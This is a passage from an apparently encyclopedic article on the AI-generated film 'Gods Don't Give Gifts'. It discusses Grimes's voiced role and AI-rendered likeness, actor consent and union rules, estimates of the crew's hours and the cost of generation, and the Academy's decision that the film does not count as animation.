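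In the clip that accompanied the casting news, Alda berates the dealer, then stalks off with her faceless guard. mxdwn Movies' *AI-Generated Movie Includes Performance By Grimes* (2026) describes her as pompous and "dressed in a skeletal fashion". The YouTuber Mike Majlak appears alongside her, according to Dellinger, who doesn't name his character.

The makers have not published Alda's screen time. Several reports call the part a cameo, and Inquisitr calls her appearance brief. Even five minutes would be less than 5% of the film. The jaded aristocrat at the centre of one of the four stories sounds a lot like Alda, but a lead role would not be a cameo, so she is more likely a minor character in that story or a different bored aristocrat.

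### How the role changed

Grimes followed London on X and posted there about her interest in his work. London replied by asking if she wanted to star in one of his projects. The post IDs in Dellinger's links include timestamps, which place the two posts about 15 minutes apart on 16 March 2026. mxdwn Movies reports instead that London approached her through mutual acquaintances. Both accounts could be true if the acquaintances arranged the details after the public exchange.

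In a statement quoted by Takahashi, London said that "we created the character of Zayinth Alda for her". According to Variety, however, London and his co-writer, Jacob Batchelor, rewrote an existing role to suit her. The dates fit Variety's account better, because London describes a year of work on the feature and the first trailer came out only seven months after the exchange on X. London's statement could still be loosely true if the rewrite gave the character a new name, face and personality.

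The rewrite also removed the role's British accent. According to Dellinger, Alda is the only character in the film without one, which "breaks the world a little". Software can now change a speaker's accent, so London could have tried to keep the British one. Changing the script instead suggests the makers wanted Grimes to sound like herself.

### A session in three countries

Grimes recorded her lines at home in Los Angeles. London took part from Stockholm, and the editor and sound engineer worked from Romania. When it was ten in the morning for Grimes, it would usually be seven in the evening for London and eight for the other two.

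Remote sessions are common in voice work. Typically, a microphone at the actor's end records a full-quality file while the director listens over a call and asks for changes.

Neither account of the session mentions the actor who plays the dealer. If that actor was absent, Grimes recorded her side of the argument alone or with someone else reading the dealer's lines, and the editor combined separate recordings, as is common in animated films. The editor would then have partly determined the pauses between speakers, so if Alda tends to interrupt, that may not come from Grimes's performance.

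Grimes had previously voiced the cyborg pop star Lizzy Wizzy in the 2020 video game *Cyberpunk 2077*. According to mxdwn Movies, *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is her first appearance in a film.

### Whether she was ever in front of a camera

Inquisitr reports that Grimes "makes a brief physical appearance", which suggests that somebody filmed her. It gives no source for the phrase, and its newsroom uses AI tools to produce stories.

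The other evidence strongly suggests that Grimes's likeness was generated. Inquisitr itself opens by repeating the CBS News report that AI made every image in the film. Dellinger concludes from Variety's account of the home recording that Grimes "wasn't actually on screen for any of it". Fable's press release, as summarised by gen-ai.news, describes her part as a real actor's voice paired with an AI-rendered likeness. "Physical appearance" probably means that Alda looks like Grimes, whereas the other voice actors contributed only their voices.

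A second gen-ai.news article errs in the other direction by calling the part an "AI-generated cameo", which would cover the voice as well.

A generated likeness can still start from photographs or footage of a real person. London and Fable have not disclosed what material they used, and the main methods would have asked very different things of Grimes:

- **Her name in a prompt.** An image model that has learned from captioned photographs of a celebrity may be able to draw her from her name. Many commercial services restrict this, and the resemblance tends to wander.
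- **Photographs as visual references.** The crew supplies a few pictures of her face and asks an image model to put her in costume. Grimes would only have to approve the pictures, and plenty already exist.
- **Fine-tuning.** The crew trains an existing model a little further on perhaps 20 or 30 photographs, so that it learns her face in particular.
- **A scan.** Cameras record her head from all sides to make a three-dimensional model. She would have to visit a studio or use a portable scanner.
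- **A driving video.** Someone films her acting the scene, and software transfers her expressions and gestures to the generated character.

Fine-tuning sounds like a large job, but a common shortcut makes it small. A model stores what it has learned in big tables of numbers called weights. The shortcut, known as LoRA, leaves a table *W* alone and learns a correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

*B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. Someone with one good graphics card can often train a usable likeness this way in an afternoon.

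Photographs are the most likely source for Alda. They fit the crew's practice of preparing visual references for its characters, and they would have let Grimes do all her work from home. The mechanical-looking mask would also help, because viewers can recognise its distinctive, fixed shape and the model has less skin to get wrong. A driving video is possible, since London may have watched her on a video call, but none of the reports mentions one, even though the makers could have promoted the film by saying that she acted the scene physically.

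### Who made the gesture

Popular AI asks who gets credit for the look Alda gives the dealer before she walks out if an actor records the lines and licenses her face. The making-of documentary doesn't discuss Alda's movements, and the makers have not said who planned, prompted or chose them.

Consider the moment when Alda turns to leave. Several people probably contributed to it:

1. The writers decided that she leaves, and why.
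2. Grimes's last word determined roughly when she could go, and the contempt in her voice, if that is how she played it, told the crew what the turn should look like.
3. Someone working on the animation chose the direction of the turn and described it in a prompt.
4. The video model supplied everything the prompt left out, such as how far her chin lifts and whether her shoulder moves before her hips. It drew on patterns in footage of a great many people, none of whom anyone could now identify.
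5. Someone watched the results and kept one.
6. The editor chose the frame on which the shot ends.

In ordinary computer animation, one person often does most of steps 3 to 5. An animator would decide, for example, to lift Alda's chin. In motion capture, the actor's own body supplies the movement. Andy Serkis acted out Gollum for *The Lord of the Rings*, and although animators changed a good deal afterwards, they had a record of what he did. No one has disclosed a similar record for Alda's movements.

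Choosing a clip is a weaker kind of authorship than making the movement in it. A film editor who picks the best of nine takes deserves credit for the choice, but not for the acting.

A reasonable test of whether a gesture has an author is whether anyone would have discarded the clip if the gesture had been different. The look at the dealer would probably pass, because London's crew plans where characters look and discards clips that get it wrong. The people who set that requirement are the look's authors in much the way an animation director is. A small twitch of the fingers on the way out may fail. If nobody asked for the twitch or would have missed it, it has no author in the usual sense, although a viewer may well read it as fine acting by Grimes.

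Grimes's share would be larger if the crew used a video model that takes the voice recording as an input, because a hard stress on a word could then make the head jerk, even though she didn't choose that movement.

Copyright law is stricter than this test. The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control to be the author of a model's output. People can still hold copyright in how they select, arrange or alter generated material. On that view, the edited scene can have human authors even if nobody counts as the author of Alda's turn.

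### Consent and pay

London and a spokesperson for Grimes both say that she authorised the use of her likeness without payment, according to Popular AI, which cites Variety. This is fairly strong evidence because it comes from both sides of the agreement. However, it concerns only her likeness, so Grimes may have received a fee for the recording session or a share of the film's income.

The makers have also not said what else they may do with her face. AceShowbiz reports that she already features in advertising, on digital billboards in Times Square. A detailed licence would also cover sequels, new scenes, merchandise, the training of other models, and whether she can veto what Alda does. These terms matter more than they would for a filmed cameo, because a producer with good reference pictures can make another scene without her, whereas a filmed actor would have to come back. Since minds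 change bodies in the story, the writers could even give Alda's face to somebody else.

Most actors lack the reasons Grimes had for agreeing. She has long been enthusiastic about AI art, she doesn't depend on acting for a living, and the part brought her publicity. It also brought the film publicity, and Cheng's headline for TheWrap lists both Grimes and London's YouTube following as things the filmmakers hope to tap.

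Her terms would be a poor benchmark if the practice spreads. In the production notes, Fable predicts that actors, athletes and musicians will increasingly give vocal performances in AI-animated films that also show their likeness. A footballer could fit such a role into a free afternoon. For a working actor, it might replace several paid days on set with one recording session, and a separate fee for using the actor's likeness would be the obvious way to make up some of the lost pay.

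In 2023, Grimes invited musicians to release songs using an AI version of her voice in return for half the royalties. For the film, she recorded the voice herself, while the pictures were generated with AI. In comments about her song "Artificial Angels", reported by Stereogum, she wrote that its only AI was the voice at the beginning and end, and that she opposed AI music "in some forms".

### Digital replicas and synthetic performers

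SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, distinguishes in its contracts between digital replicas, which reproduce an identifiable person's voice or likeness, and synthetic performers, which look human but don't resemble any identifiable person. The union's 2026 TV/Theatrical agreement protects actors differently in the two cases, according to Popular AI.

CP24's *AI character Tilly Norwood is cast in first feature film* (2026) covers both a synthetic performer and a digital replica. Norwood is a synthetic performer because she is an invented character with no actor behind her. The digital replica is an AI recreation of Val Kilmer, who died in 2025, and it is due to appear in a film. The film critic Richard Crouse told CP24 that the result would be "a mirage of Val Kilmer" and that nobody should confuse it with acting.

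The protections differ because only a replica copies a specific actor, who can refuse. Under the union's previous agreement, from 2023, a producer generally had to get the actor's consent to a replica and give a reasonably specific description of how the film would use it. For a synthetic performer in a human role, the producer had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

Alda is much closer to a replica, because the filmmakers reworked her to look like Grimes and use Grimes's name to sell the film. The 2023 wording also excluded any character with a human voice from the definition of a synthetic performer. If actors voice all the film's other speaking characters, that would exclude them too, even those whose faces are entirely invented.

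Neither definition of a replica in the 2023 agreement quite fits Grimes's case, though. One covered replicas made with the actor's physical participation during a job, such as a scan on set, and the actor was generally paid for the days she would have worked in person. The other covered replicas made from existing material, but only where the actor had no employment in that role. Grimes was engaged for the role, but the crew may have built her face from old photographs. The 2026 text may have closed this gap. If it didn't, and Fable is right about where casting is going, the gap will matter to many other actors.

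It is unclear whether the 2026 agreement covers *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. The agreement binds producers who have signed it, and neither Fable nor London has said publicly that the production did. Recording in Los Angeles doesn't by itself bring a film under the agreement. The union also has separate contracts for low-budget films, with lower minimum fees. The lack of payment for the likeness doesn't settle the question either, because the production could have been non-union or had a special arrangement with Grimes.

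Since 2025, California law has made replica clauses unenforceable if they let a producer replace work the actor would have done in person, don't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and were signed by an actor without a lawyer or union negotiating for her. As a famous musician, Grimes probably has a lawyer, so the law is likely to help her less than it helps unknown actors.

### "Stars" and "performs"

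The makers describe Grimes's role in the terms used for any actor. London has said he can't wait for audiences "to see her performance", and GamesBeat ran a still supplied by Fable with the caption that Grimes "stars" in the film.

Breihan asked in Stereogum whether a cameo in an AI film requires anyone to perform in front of a camera, or whether the celebrity just signs off and "someone types your name into a prompt". Dellinger thought the film seemed to have worked Grimes in "with a couple of new prompts". Grimes did perform at the session, with a director listening, and she contributed to the character's design, which partly answers Breihan's question. Celebrities do about the same for a small part in a Pixar film, and few people object when the publicity calls it a performance.

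London's verb is misleading because Grimes didn't perform what audiences will see. Characters in Pixar films rarely look like their actors, so viewers don't assume that the actors performed the facial expressions. Alda looks like Grimes and speaks with her voice, so viewers will naturally credit Grimes with the expressions too. "Grimes voices Zayinth Alda, with her likeness generated by AI" would avoid the confusion, though it would be less exciting publicity.

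"Stars" is harder to defend, even though audiences are used to generous billing for famous people in small parts. The word suggests a leading role, and nearly every outlet that describes the size of Grimes's part calls it a cameo.

Dellinger's better objection is about how films create stars. The horror film *Obsession* made Inde Navarrette a breakout star because audiences responded to her performance, and Dellinger asks what the equivalent would be for an AI film. Grimes isn't an example, since she was already famous. A better test would be an unknown voice actor whose work in the film led to other parts. Camp quotes one early audience comment that praises the voice actors without naming any, but warns that it's impossible to know whether the commenters had seen the film.

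## The size of the crew and the cost of the production

According to Inquisitr, London says that about 31 people worked on *Gods Don't Give Gifts* and that the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year. Nobody outside the production seems to have checked these figures. Neither London nor Fable appears to have published a budget, but if the crew earned ordinary wages, their pay probably cost a good deal more than generating the pictures.

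### Who the 31 people were

It isn't clear whether the 31 people include the voice actors. Inquisitr reports that about 31 people "worked on it", which could include actors who worked only briefly. bdnews24 lists the voices separately from the crew, which suggests that the actors are not among the 31, but this may only be a result of paraphrasing.

"About thirty-one" is also oddly exact for an estimate. Perhaps somebody counted the names on a list, such as a draft of the credits. In a count like that, someone who recorded footsteps for two weeks counts as much as the director.

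Public reports identify these people and jobs:

| Job | Person | Known place of work |
|---|---|---|
| Director and co-writer | Zack London | Stockholm, at least for Grimes's session |
| Co-writer | Jacob Batchelor | – |
| Producer | Edward Saatchi | – |
| Animation lead | Alexandru Mihai | – |
| Editor | Razvan Ilinca | Romania |
| Sound engineer | Unnamed | Romania |
| Foley artist | Marian Balan | – |
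| Voice actors | Grimes, Ben Kersley, Sam Dale, Victor Tapia | Los Angeles (Grimes) |

That is seven people, not counting the actors. If the 31 are all crew, the other 24 are unaccounted for. Most of them probably worked on the pictures, since somebody had to make the visual references, write the prompts and go through the clips, and Mihai's title suggests there was a team to lead. The rest could include composers and some of Fable's staff.

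### How many hours they worked

A person-hour is one hour of work by one person. If all 31 people worked 60 hours a week for 50 weeks, the total is 93,000 person-hours. If only ten of them did, those ten worked 30,000 person-hours.

The larger figure, 93,000, is an upper bound. It follows from a literal reading of Inquisitr's sentence that "the team" worked those weeks. But a Foley artist normally starts once the edit is nearly finished, voice actors record for days rather than months, and a production usually adds picture crew as it grows.

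Employment law also makes the larger figure less likely. The crew members whose workplaces are public were in Sweden and Romania, where European Union law generally limits employees to an average of 48 hours a week. The limit doesn't apply to the self-employed, and senior managers can be exempt. A year of 60-hour weeks is therefore more plausible for London and a few freelancers close to him than for 31 employees.

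The true total is probably nearer to 30,000 hours. If ten people worked the full year and the other 21 averaged eight 40-hour weeks each, the 21 would add only 6,720 hours, for a total of about 37,000. The least certain part of this estimate is the figure of ten, because London has not said how many people worked the long weeks.

Even 30,000 hours comes to about 280 hours for each minute of the finished film, or 23 hours for each shot if the average shot lasts five seconds. London's team still worked faster than on *The Patchwright*, averaging nearly nine minutes of film a month on the feature compared with five. A bigger crew, better tools or less fussing over each shot could explain the difference.

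### The missing budget

Inquisitr's summary of London's interviews gives the crew and the hours but no sum of money.

The Times Square billboards and Oscar screenings give little indication of the production budget, because film accountants count such spending separately from the cost of making a film. The distributor usually pays for it, and a cheap film can easily cost more to advertise than to produce. Grimes licensed her likeness for free, which did lower the production budget, though by an unknown amount.

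The makers may have a commercial reason not to disclose the film's budget, since a very low figure would undercut Saatchi's "human-made" pitch to cinemas, while a high one would weaken the argument that AI makes ambitious films affordable.

### What the clips might have cost

Three numbers determine most of the cost of generating a film's clips:

*cost* = *T* × *r* × *p*

Here *T* is the running time in seconds, *r* is the number of seconds generated for each second kept, and *p* is the price of a generated second. Only *T* is known outside the production. The film runs 107 minutes, so *T* is 6,420 seconds.

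The ratio *r* is higher than the number of attempts per shot, because the editor also trims the clip that is kept. In the invented shot of the preacher, the line lasts three seconds. If the crew makes ten five-second clips and keeps three seconds of one, it has paid for 50 seconds and used three, so *r* is nearly 17 rather than 10.

Both *r* and *p* can be roughly estimated for *Hell Grind*, the AI fantasy feature that the software company Higgsfield showed in Cannes in May 2026. Higgsfield publicised a ratio of 64 clips made for every one kept in the first 25 minutes. But each prompt returned about 15 seconds of footage, according to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*, so the 16,181 generations amount to about 67 hours of video, or about 160 seconds for every second kept.

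The company puts computing costs for the whole 95-minute film at $400,000, according to The Philippine Herald's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*. If the rest of the film used as many clips per minute as the first part, and all the money went on video, each second of generated video cost about 43 cents. Google listed a similar price for its video model Veo 3 in late 2025: 40 cents a second, or 15 cents for a faster version. It had cut the standard price from 75 cents a few months earlier.

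Putting London's running time together with Google's two prices gives the following costs:

| Seconds generated per second kept | At $0.15 a second | At $0.40 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10,000 | $26,000 |
| 50 | $48,000 | $128,000 |
| 160 | $154,000 | $411,000 |

These sums are an illustration, not an estimate of the film's budget. London has not said which video model the crew used, heavy users often pay less than the list price, and higher-resolution video for a cinema screen can cost more.

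The table also leaves out still pictures, but these cost little. In 2025 Google charged about four cents for a picture from Nano Banana, the image editor that London used on *The Patchwright*, so even 100,000 stills would have cost only about $4,000. A five-second clip at 40 cents a second costs $2, as much as 50 stills. London therefore has a strong financial reason to perfect a picture before animating it, because a mistake such as the wrong coat on the preacher costs far less to correct in a still than in a clip.

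### Wages beside computing

At an assumed $25 an hour, 30,000 hours of work would have cost $750,000 and 93,000 hours about $2.3 million. At $50 an hour, both figures double. The lowest of these sums is nearly twice the highest in the table of generation costs. Computing would have cost as much as labour only if the crew had generated as wastefully as *Hell Grind*'s did, paid the higher price for generation, worked only 30,000 hours, and earned less than $14 an hour.

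This assumes that people were paid wages. London and his closest colleagues may have worked for a share of the income, or for little up front, as people often do on a first feature. The cash budget could then have been quite small even though the film took a huge amount of work.

If labour is the larger cost, cheaper generation alone won't make films like this much cheaper. In this illustration, halving Google's price would save at most about $205,000, while cutting the crew's hours by a third would save $250,000 even on the low assumptions. A tool that keeps a character's face consistent, so that nobody has to repair it, could be worth more to London than a discount on clips.

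### Why *Hell Grind* looks so much cheaper

Higgsfield says 15 people made *Hell Grind* for under $500,000 and that generation took 14 days. Computing accounted for four-fifths of the cost, while the proportions were probably reversed on London's film. That left at most $100,000 for everything else on *Hell Grind*, or less than $7,000 per team member.

If all 15 worked 12 hours a day for the whole fortnight, they put in about 2,500 hours, or 27 hours for each minute of film. That is around a tenth of the lower figure for *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. The two totals cover different things, so the gap doesn't show that London's crew was slower or took more care. London's year seems to cover the whole production, while Higgsfield's fortnight covers generation. The New World's *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie* notes that it is unclear whether the fortnight included writing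 the screenplay. The article also reports that IMDbPro, the industry's database of credits, listed nobody for any job on the film.

At the first episode's rate, the whole film would have needed more than 61,000 generations, or about 290 a day for each of the 15 people. That pace is possible, but the team could not have typed every prompt in full. Creative Bloq reports that prompts often ran to around 3,000 words. If they all had, the prompts for the first 25 minutes would total 48 million words. Most of that must have been standard text that the team pasted in repeatedly, such as the prefixes that fixed the camera, lens and lighting, or the instruction "no floating props".

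Higgsfield also had a strong incentive to report a low cost, because it sells access to video tools and *Hell Grind* was a demonstration of them. Patton (2026) reports in *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You* that the company doesn't claim to be a film studio and regards its features as teaching tools. The reported cost may exclude staff Higgsfield already employed or software it already owned. Creative Bloq was also wary of the company's publicity, because headlines had placed the premiere at the Cannes Film Festival when it was a side event nearby.

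Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, put the cost of a comparable traditional film at about $50 million, a hundred times as much. The Philippine Herald quotes the figure without a breakdown. The figure also depends on which films count as comparable. A studio that spent $50 million on an action fantasy would expect famous actors and a script revised many times, and *Hell Grind* had neither.

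### *Catacombs*, made by one person

*Catacombs*, a short by the French director Kévin Mendiboure, is at the other end of the scale. *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026) reports that one filmmaker made it in 242 hours. That is about four of London's 60-hour weeks.

Mendiboure's figures suggest that producing and judging a clip takes roughly four and a half minutes, or 13 generations an hour. If London's film needed 69,000 generations, as it would at *Hell Grind*'s rate, they would take about 5,200 hours at that pace. That is around a sixth of the 30,000 hours that ten people would have worked on the feature. The rest would have to be the design of the world, the stills, the recording, the sound, the edit and the many conversations that a person working alone doesn't need.

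This comparison is loose because a generation may mean a still on one film and a clip on another. Keeping a character consistent is also much easier in a short than over 107 minutes. If the preacher appears in four shots, one person can remember how his collar sits, but in a feature with four stories, somebody has to keep records for others to consult.

The scale of *Catacombs* is close to what Mikhail Kumarov, one of *Hell Grind*'s directors, hopes for. "The future is one person making a whole film," he says in a behind-the-scenes video quoted by Creative Bloq, comparing the filmmaker to a novelist or a manga artist. One person could already do this without generative AI, though slowly. The Latvian director Gints Zilbalodis spent about three and a half years making *Away* (2019), a 75-minute computer-animated feature, alone.

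### A conventional animated film

Zilbalodis's next film, *Flow* (2024), is a useful comparison because it was made cheaply with conventional animation. The 85-minute film won the Oscar for best animated feature. A small team in Latvia, France and Belgium made it in Blender, a free 3D program, for about €3.5 million over around five and a half years.

| Film | Length | People | Reported time | Reported cost |
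|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | 107 minutes | About 31 | A year | None published |
| *Hell Grind* | 95 minutes | 15 | 14 days of generation | Under $500,000 |
| *Catacombs* | Short | 1 | 242 hours | – |
| *Flow* | 85 minutes | A small team | About 5½ years | About €3.5 million |

At *Flow*'s cost per minute, a 107-minute film would cost about €4.4 million. On the assumptions above, with wages at $25 an hour, London's film might have cost between $0.8 million and $2.7 million. That would be a real saving, but far smaller than Higgsfield's hundredfold figure. The saving in time is clearer, although *Flow*'s five and a half years include raising the money and setting up a studio, and London had already made tens of thousands of pictures of his universe before he began the feature.

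The two films also look very different. *Flow* has animals and no dialogue, so its animators didn't have to make human faces convincing or match lips to words. Its surfaces are simple and look almost painted. London wants crowded slums and weathered faces in nearly photographic detail, which would make a conventional computer-animated film much more expensive. Most large studio animations cost many times what *Flow* did.

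### Unaffordable images and lost jobs

In a remark quoted by Inquisitr, London defends the method by saying it lets the team do things that would be "prohibitively expensive to do any other way". He is probably right about these particular images. An independent director can't build East Cinder as a set, and paying a visual-effects company to fill 107 minutes with it would cost tens of millions of dollars.

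Without generative tools, London could still have made a smaller film. *Iron Lung*, the horror film whose release Fable is copying, reportedly cost about $3 million and takes place almost entirely inside a small submarine, a setting that suits a low budget. With a similar sum, London could have filmed one of his four stories in a few rooms. That film would have lost most of what his followers like about his work, but it would have employed a camera crew, a costume department and actors for several weeks.

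The AI film's effect on jobs depends on what it replaced. If London would otherwise have kept making free shorts, the feature created work for about 31 people without taking work from anyone. If he or Fable would otherwise have raised money for a modest live-action film, the feature replaced some jobs with others. The first seems more likely, given both men's backgrounds in AI.

But Hollywood is mostly worried about other films, because a method that lets outsiders make films they couldn't otherwise afford also lets studios make theirs with fewer people. Cheng writes that studios are already using AI more for special effects and in pre-production and post-production. Mashrabov's comparison with a $50 million film is a sales pitch to these studios, and a large part of the $49.5 million he offers to save them would come from workers' pay.

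*The AI Movie ‘Hell Grind’ Made Me Feel Something Real* (2026) offers some early evidence of losses, reporting that some actors in short dramas (cheap serials for phones) are already losing roles to AI characters. Actors in these serials tend to be early in their careers. A film like London's, with voice actors in every speaking part, would at least leave them some work.

The director Steven Soderbergh, who used AI for parts of a documentary about John Lennon, has compared the technology to the drum machine. "We still have drummers," he said. The New World replies that he should try being a session drummer in the 1980s, when the machines arrived. The reply is fair, because an occupation can survive while many of the people in it lose their living. Drummers who played on other people's records were more exposed than those whose bands had an audience. By the same reasoning, directors with a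 following, like London, have much less to fear from these tools than the people who build other directors' sets.

London's 60-hour weeks suggest that this kind of filmmaking still needs a great deal of skilled work, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to be paid for it. But they also resemble the long periods of overtime for which visual-effects companies and games studios are notorious. A crew of 45 working 40 hours a week could have done the same amount of work as 30 people working 60. If the budget couldn't cover the extra 15 people, the film was affordable partly because its crew worked evenings and weekends.

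## Whether the film is fully AI-generated, and whether it is animation

Generative AI made all the pictures in *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, but people wrote, voiced and edited the film. In November the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, decided that the film doesn't count as animation. The makers said they would appeal, and no result was public as of 6 December 2026.

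### Two meanings of "fully AI-generated"

"Fully AI-generated" can mean that generative models made every image in a film, or that they made every part of it, including the script and the sound. Journalists who use the phrase about London's film generally mean the images. CBS News calls it "a fully AI feature" in a report that also includes London's statement about human voices and music.

| Part of the film | Who or what made it | AI-generated? |
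|---|---|---|
| Script | Zack London and Jacob Batchelor | No, by all accounts |
| Design | The crew, probably with image models | Partly |
| Image | Generative models | Yes |
| Movement | A video model, following the crew's plans | Yes |
| Voice | Actors | No |
| Music | People, according to London | No, if London is right |
| Sound effects | A Foley artist, plus undisclosed sources | Not entirely |
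| Editing | Razvan Ilinca | No |

The film passes the test for images. The claim that every image came from AI still allows for retouching by hand afterwards, as on *The Patchwright*.

The film is not AI-generated in every part, because actors provided the voices. That would be true even if a music generator produced some of the score. There is also slightly more evidence for human music than London's word alone. El Khyat (2026), in *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race*, mentions a composer among the 30 to 35 people involved, and Camp lists composers among the 31, though neither gives a name. Both counts also include the voice actors, which would leave fewer people to work on the pictures.

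"A film with AI-generated images" would be more accurate than "a fully AI film", and it isn't much longer.

### The Academy's rule and decision

For the 99th Oscars, which cover films released in 2026, the Academy counts a film as animated if its characters or objects seem alive because they have "movement created for them, by any human means". An October article on the awards site Cartoon Contender, *Gods Don’t Give Gifts* (2026), quotes the definition and points out that the category's rules don't mention AI.

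Two years earlier, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences (2024) required a "frame-by-frame technique" and specified that motion capture was not by itself animation. The newer definition is less strict about technique but adds the word "human". London's film would have had difficulty qualifying under the 2024 rule too, because a video model works on all the frames of a clip together.

Filmmakers who enter the category have to explain how their film qualifies. Fable has not published its explanation.

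*99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* (2026), which the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences released on 23 November, lists 38 films, and *Gods Don't Give Gifts* isn't one of them. The previous record was 35, according to Lang's *Oscars 2027* (2026), so the Academy was not short of room or unusually strict that year. It even admitted *Coyote vs. Acme*, which mixes live action and animation and whose eligibility had been in doubt.

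The list doesn't give reasons, and some films are missing simply because nobody entered them. Cartoon Contender's *2027 Oscars* (2026) relays a report from the film news site IndieWire that the Academy's Animation Branch rejected this film because it didn't meet the definition. Popular AI cites Animation World Network for the same finding, but that outlet also relied on IndieWire, so the explanation rests on one original report. The ruling itself is not in doubt, since Saatchi has responded to it publicly.

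The category also requires the main characters to be animated for at least 75% of the running time, excluding credits. This rule has kept out at least three hybrid films: *Arthur and the Invisibles*, *Yogi Bear* and *The Smurfs*. None of London's film counts toward the 75% unless generated movement is accepted as animation, in which case nearly all of it does.

But the percentage could matter a lot to other studios. If the Academy applied both rules literally, a conventional animated film could use a video model for its main characters in up to a quarter of its running time (almost 27 minutes of a 107-minute film) and still qualify. Generated crowds and backgrounds might not count towards the limit.

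Cartoon Contender wants the branch to draw a clearer line but doubts that a ban on all AI would work. For its fire characters, Pixar's *Elemental* used neural style transfer, a machine-learning technique that applies the look of one picture to another. Few people would say this means the film isn't animated.

### The appeal and the other Oscar categories

Saatchi and London said they planned to appeal, according to Popular AI, but no report confirms that they have. Camp's article of 6 December still describes the film as ineligible and quotes Saatchi as saying that it is up to the Academy where AI fits and that "we respect their decisions". That sounds more like acceptance than a plan to fight, though it doesn't rule out an appeal.

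The Academy has reversed a decision like this before. In 2022 the Animation Branch rejected Richard Linklater's *Apollo 10½* because of its live-action footage. The film used rotoscoping, in which artists draw over filmed actors. Its makers replied that less than 20% of the film used the technique, and only for the characters' outlines. In a letter quoted in Solzy at the Movies' *Apollo 10 1/2 Ineligible for Best Animated Feature* (2022), Linklater attacked the idea that some traditional techniques are "less pure or authentic" than others. The Academy later included the film in its *95th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category*, but it wasn't nominated.

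London and Saatchi have a harder case to make than Linklater's team, who could correct the branch's factual understanding of how much live action their film contained and what the artists did with it. Everybody already agrees that AI generated the images in *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, so an appeal would have to change the committee's mind about what "human means" covers, or show that the crew controlled the movement more closely than the committee realised.

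The decision applies only to the animation category. El Khyat reports that the team also entered the film for other awards, including Best Director, Adapted Screenplay and Visual Effects. The final deadline for most categories was 12 November, so the film probably can't enter any more of them.

Each of these categories raises its own difficulty:

- **Adapted Screenplay.** Under the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), a screenplay must be human-authored. That shouldn't be a problem if London and Batchelor wrote it themselves. The script presumably counts as adapted because London had already set online shorts in the same universe.
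- **Visual Effects.** Films that get far enough in this category show voters a three-minute reel of shots before and after the effects work. A film with no camera footage has no obvious "before". London could show rough stills or discarded clips, but voters would be comparing them with reels that start from a real set.
- **Best Director.** The Academy has announced no special AI rule for directing. London's planning and choice of clips would count in his favour here even if they don't make the film animated.

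Films in the animation race can also compete for Best Picture, but there is no report that Fable entered this film for that award. Its release dates might make it ineligible anyway. Since 2024 the Academy has required Best Picture contenders to expand to more cities within 45 days of opening. The wide release on 22 January comes 49 days after the Los Angeles opening, so Fable would need earlier screenings in other cities or an exception.

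Eligibility for acting is more uncertain. A role is eligible only if it appears in the film's legal billing and a human demonstrably performed it with consent. Grimes consented and recorded the voice, but the rule doesn't specify how much of a performance has to be human when a model supplies the face and body.

The Academy also has a policy that generative AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination. Members are supposed to consider how central a human was to the creative authorship. The makers could fairly cite this policy in an appeal, but it doesn't contradict the committee's decision, because it covers how to judge the films in a category and not which films belong there.

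### Who created the movement

The makers have not published a formal argument. El Khyat reports Saatchi's view that AI was a creative tool and didn't completely replace human creativity. Together with London's remarks to CBS News and the account in the making-of documentary, this suggests an argument along these lines:

1. A film is animated if people create its characters' movement, whatever tools they use.
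2. Generative models are tools, or "a new form of CGI", as London puts it.
3. People wrote, blocked, voiced, selected and edited the film.
4. Therefore people created the movement, and the film is animated.

The opposing argument starts from much the same definition:

1. A film is animated only if people create its characters' movement.
2. A video model generated the movement in every clip.
3. Describing a movement and choosing among the results is different from creating it.
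4. Therefore people didn't create the movement, and the film isn't animated.

London's comparison with CGI is better than it may sound, because software also produces much of the movement in ordinary computer animation. An animator sets the important poses, and a program fills in the frames between them. Another program calculates how the hair and clothes should swing, so nobody expects the animator to have placed every hair.

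However, the animator decides how the character moves and can correct a single pose, which London's crew can't. Using CGI also doesn't always make a film animation. A live-action film can be full of computer-generated monsters and still compete as live action. The comparison supports London's claim that the models are tools, but it doesn't fully establish that the film is animation.

Much of the work in the makers' third premise also doesn't help show that the film is animation, because people write, voice and edit live-action films too. Only the blocking, the prompts and the selection of clips affect how the characters move. Blocking is the strongest evidence of the three, because the crew decides where a character stands and looks before the model generates anything. Selection is weaker evidence, because live-action editors also choose among takes.

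The third premise of the opposing argument also has a weakness, because instructions can be very detailed. If the crew drew a stick figure for each of the 72 frames in a three-second shot of the preacher, and used the model only to paint a preacher over the figures, every image would still be AI-generated, but the crew would have created the movement much as traditional animators do. Tools that follow a sequence of poses already exist. At the other extreme, if someone types "an old preacher points at a man" and accepts the first result, nearly everything about how the preacher moves comes from the model.

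London's film lies between these extremes. The documentary describes planned glances and gestures but doesn't mention frame-by-frame poses, and London has said that AI "has a mind of its own". On this evidence, the committee's decision looks right for most of the movement on screen. The best evidence against that decision would be a shot-by-shot record of what the crew specified, which clips it rejected, and why.

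Reasonable people could disagree about the rule because "by any human means" can be read broadly, with the stress on "any", or strictly, with the stress on "human". According to Cartoon Contender, the film's IMDb page credits visual leads, designers and animation leads, but these titles don't do much to settle the question because a production can choose its own job titles.

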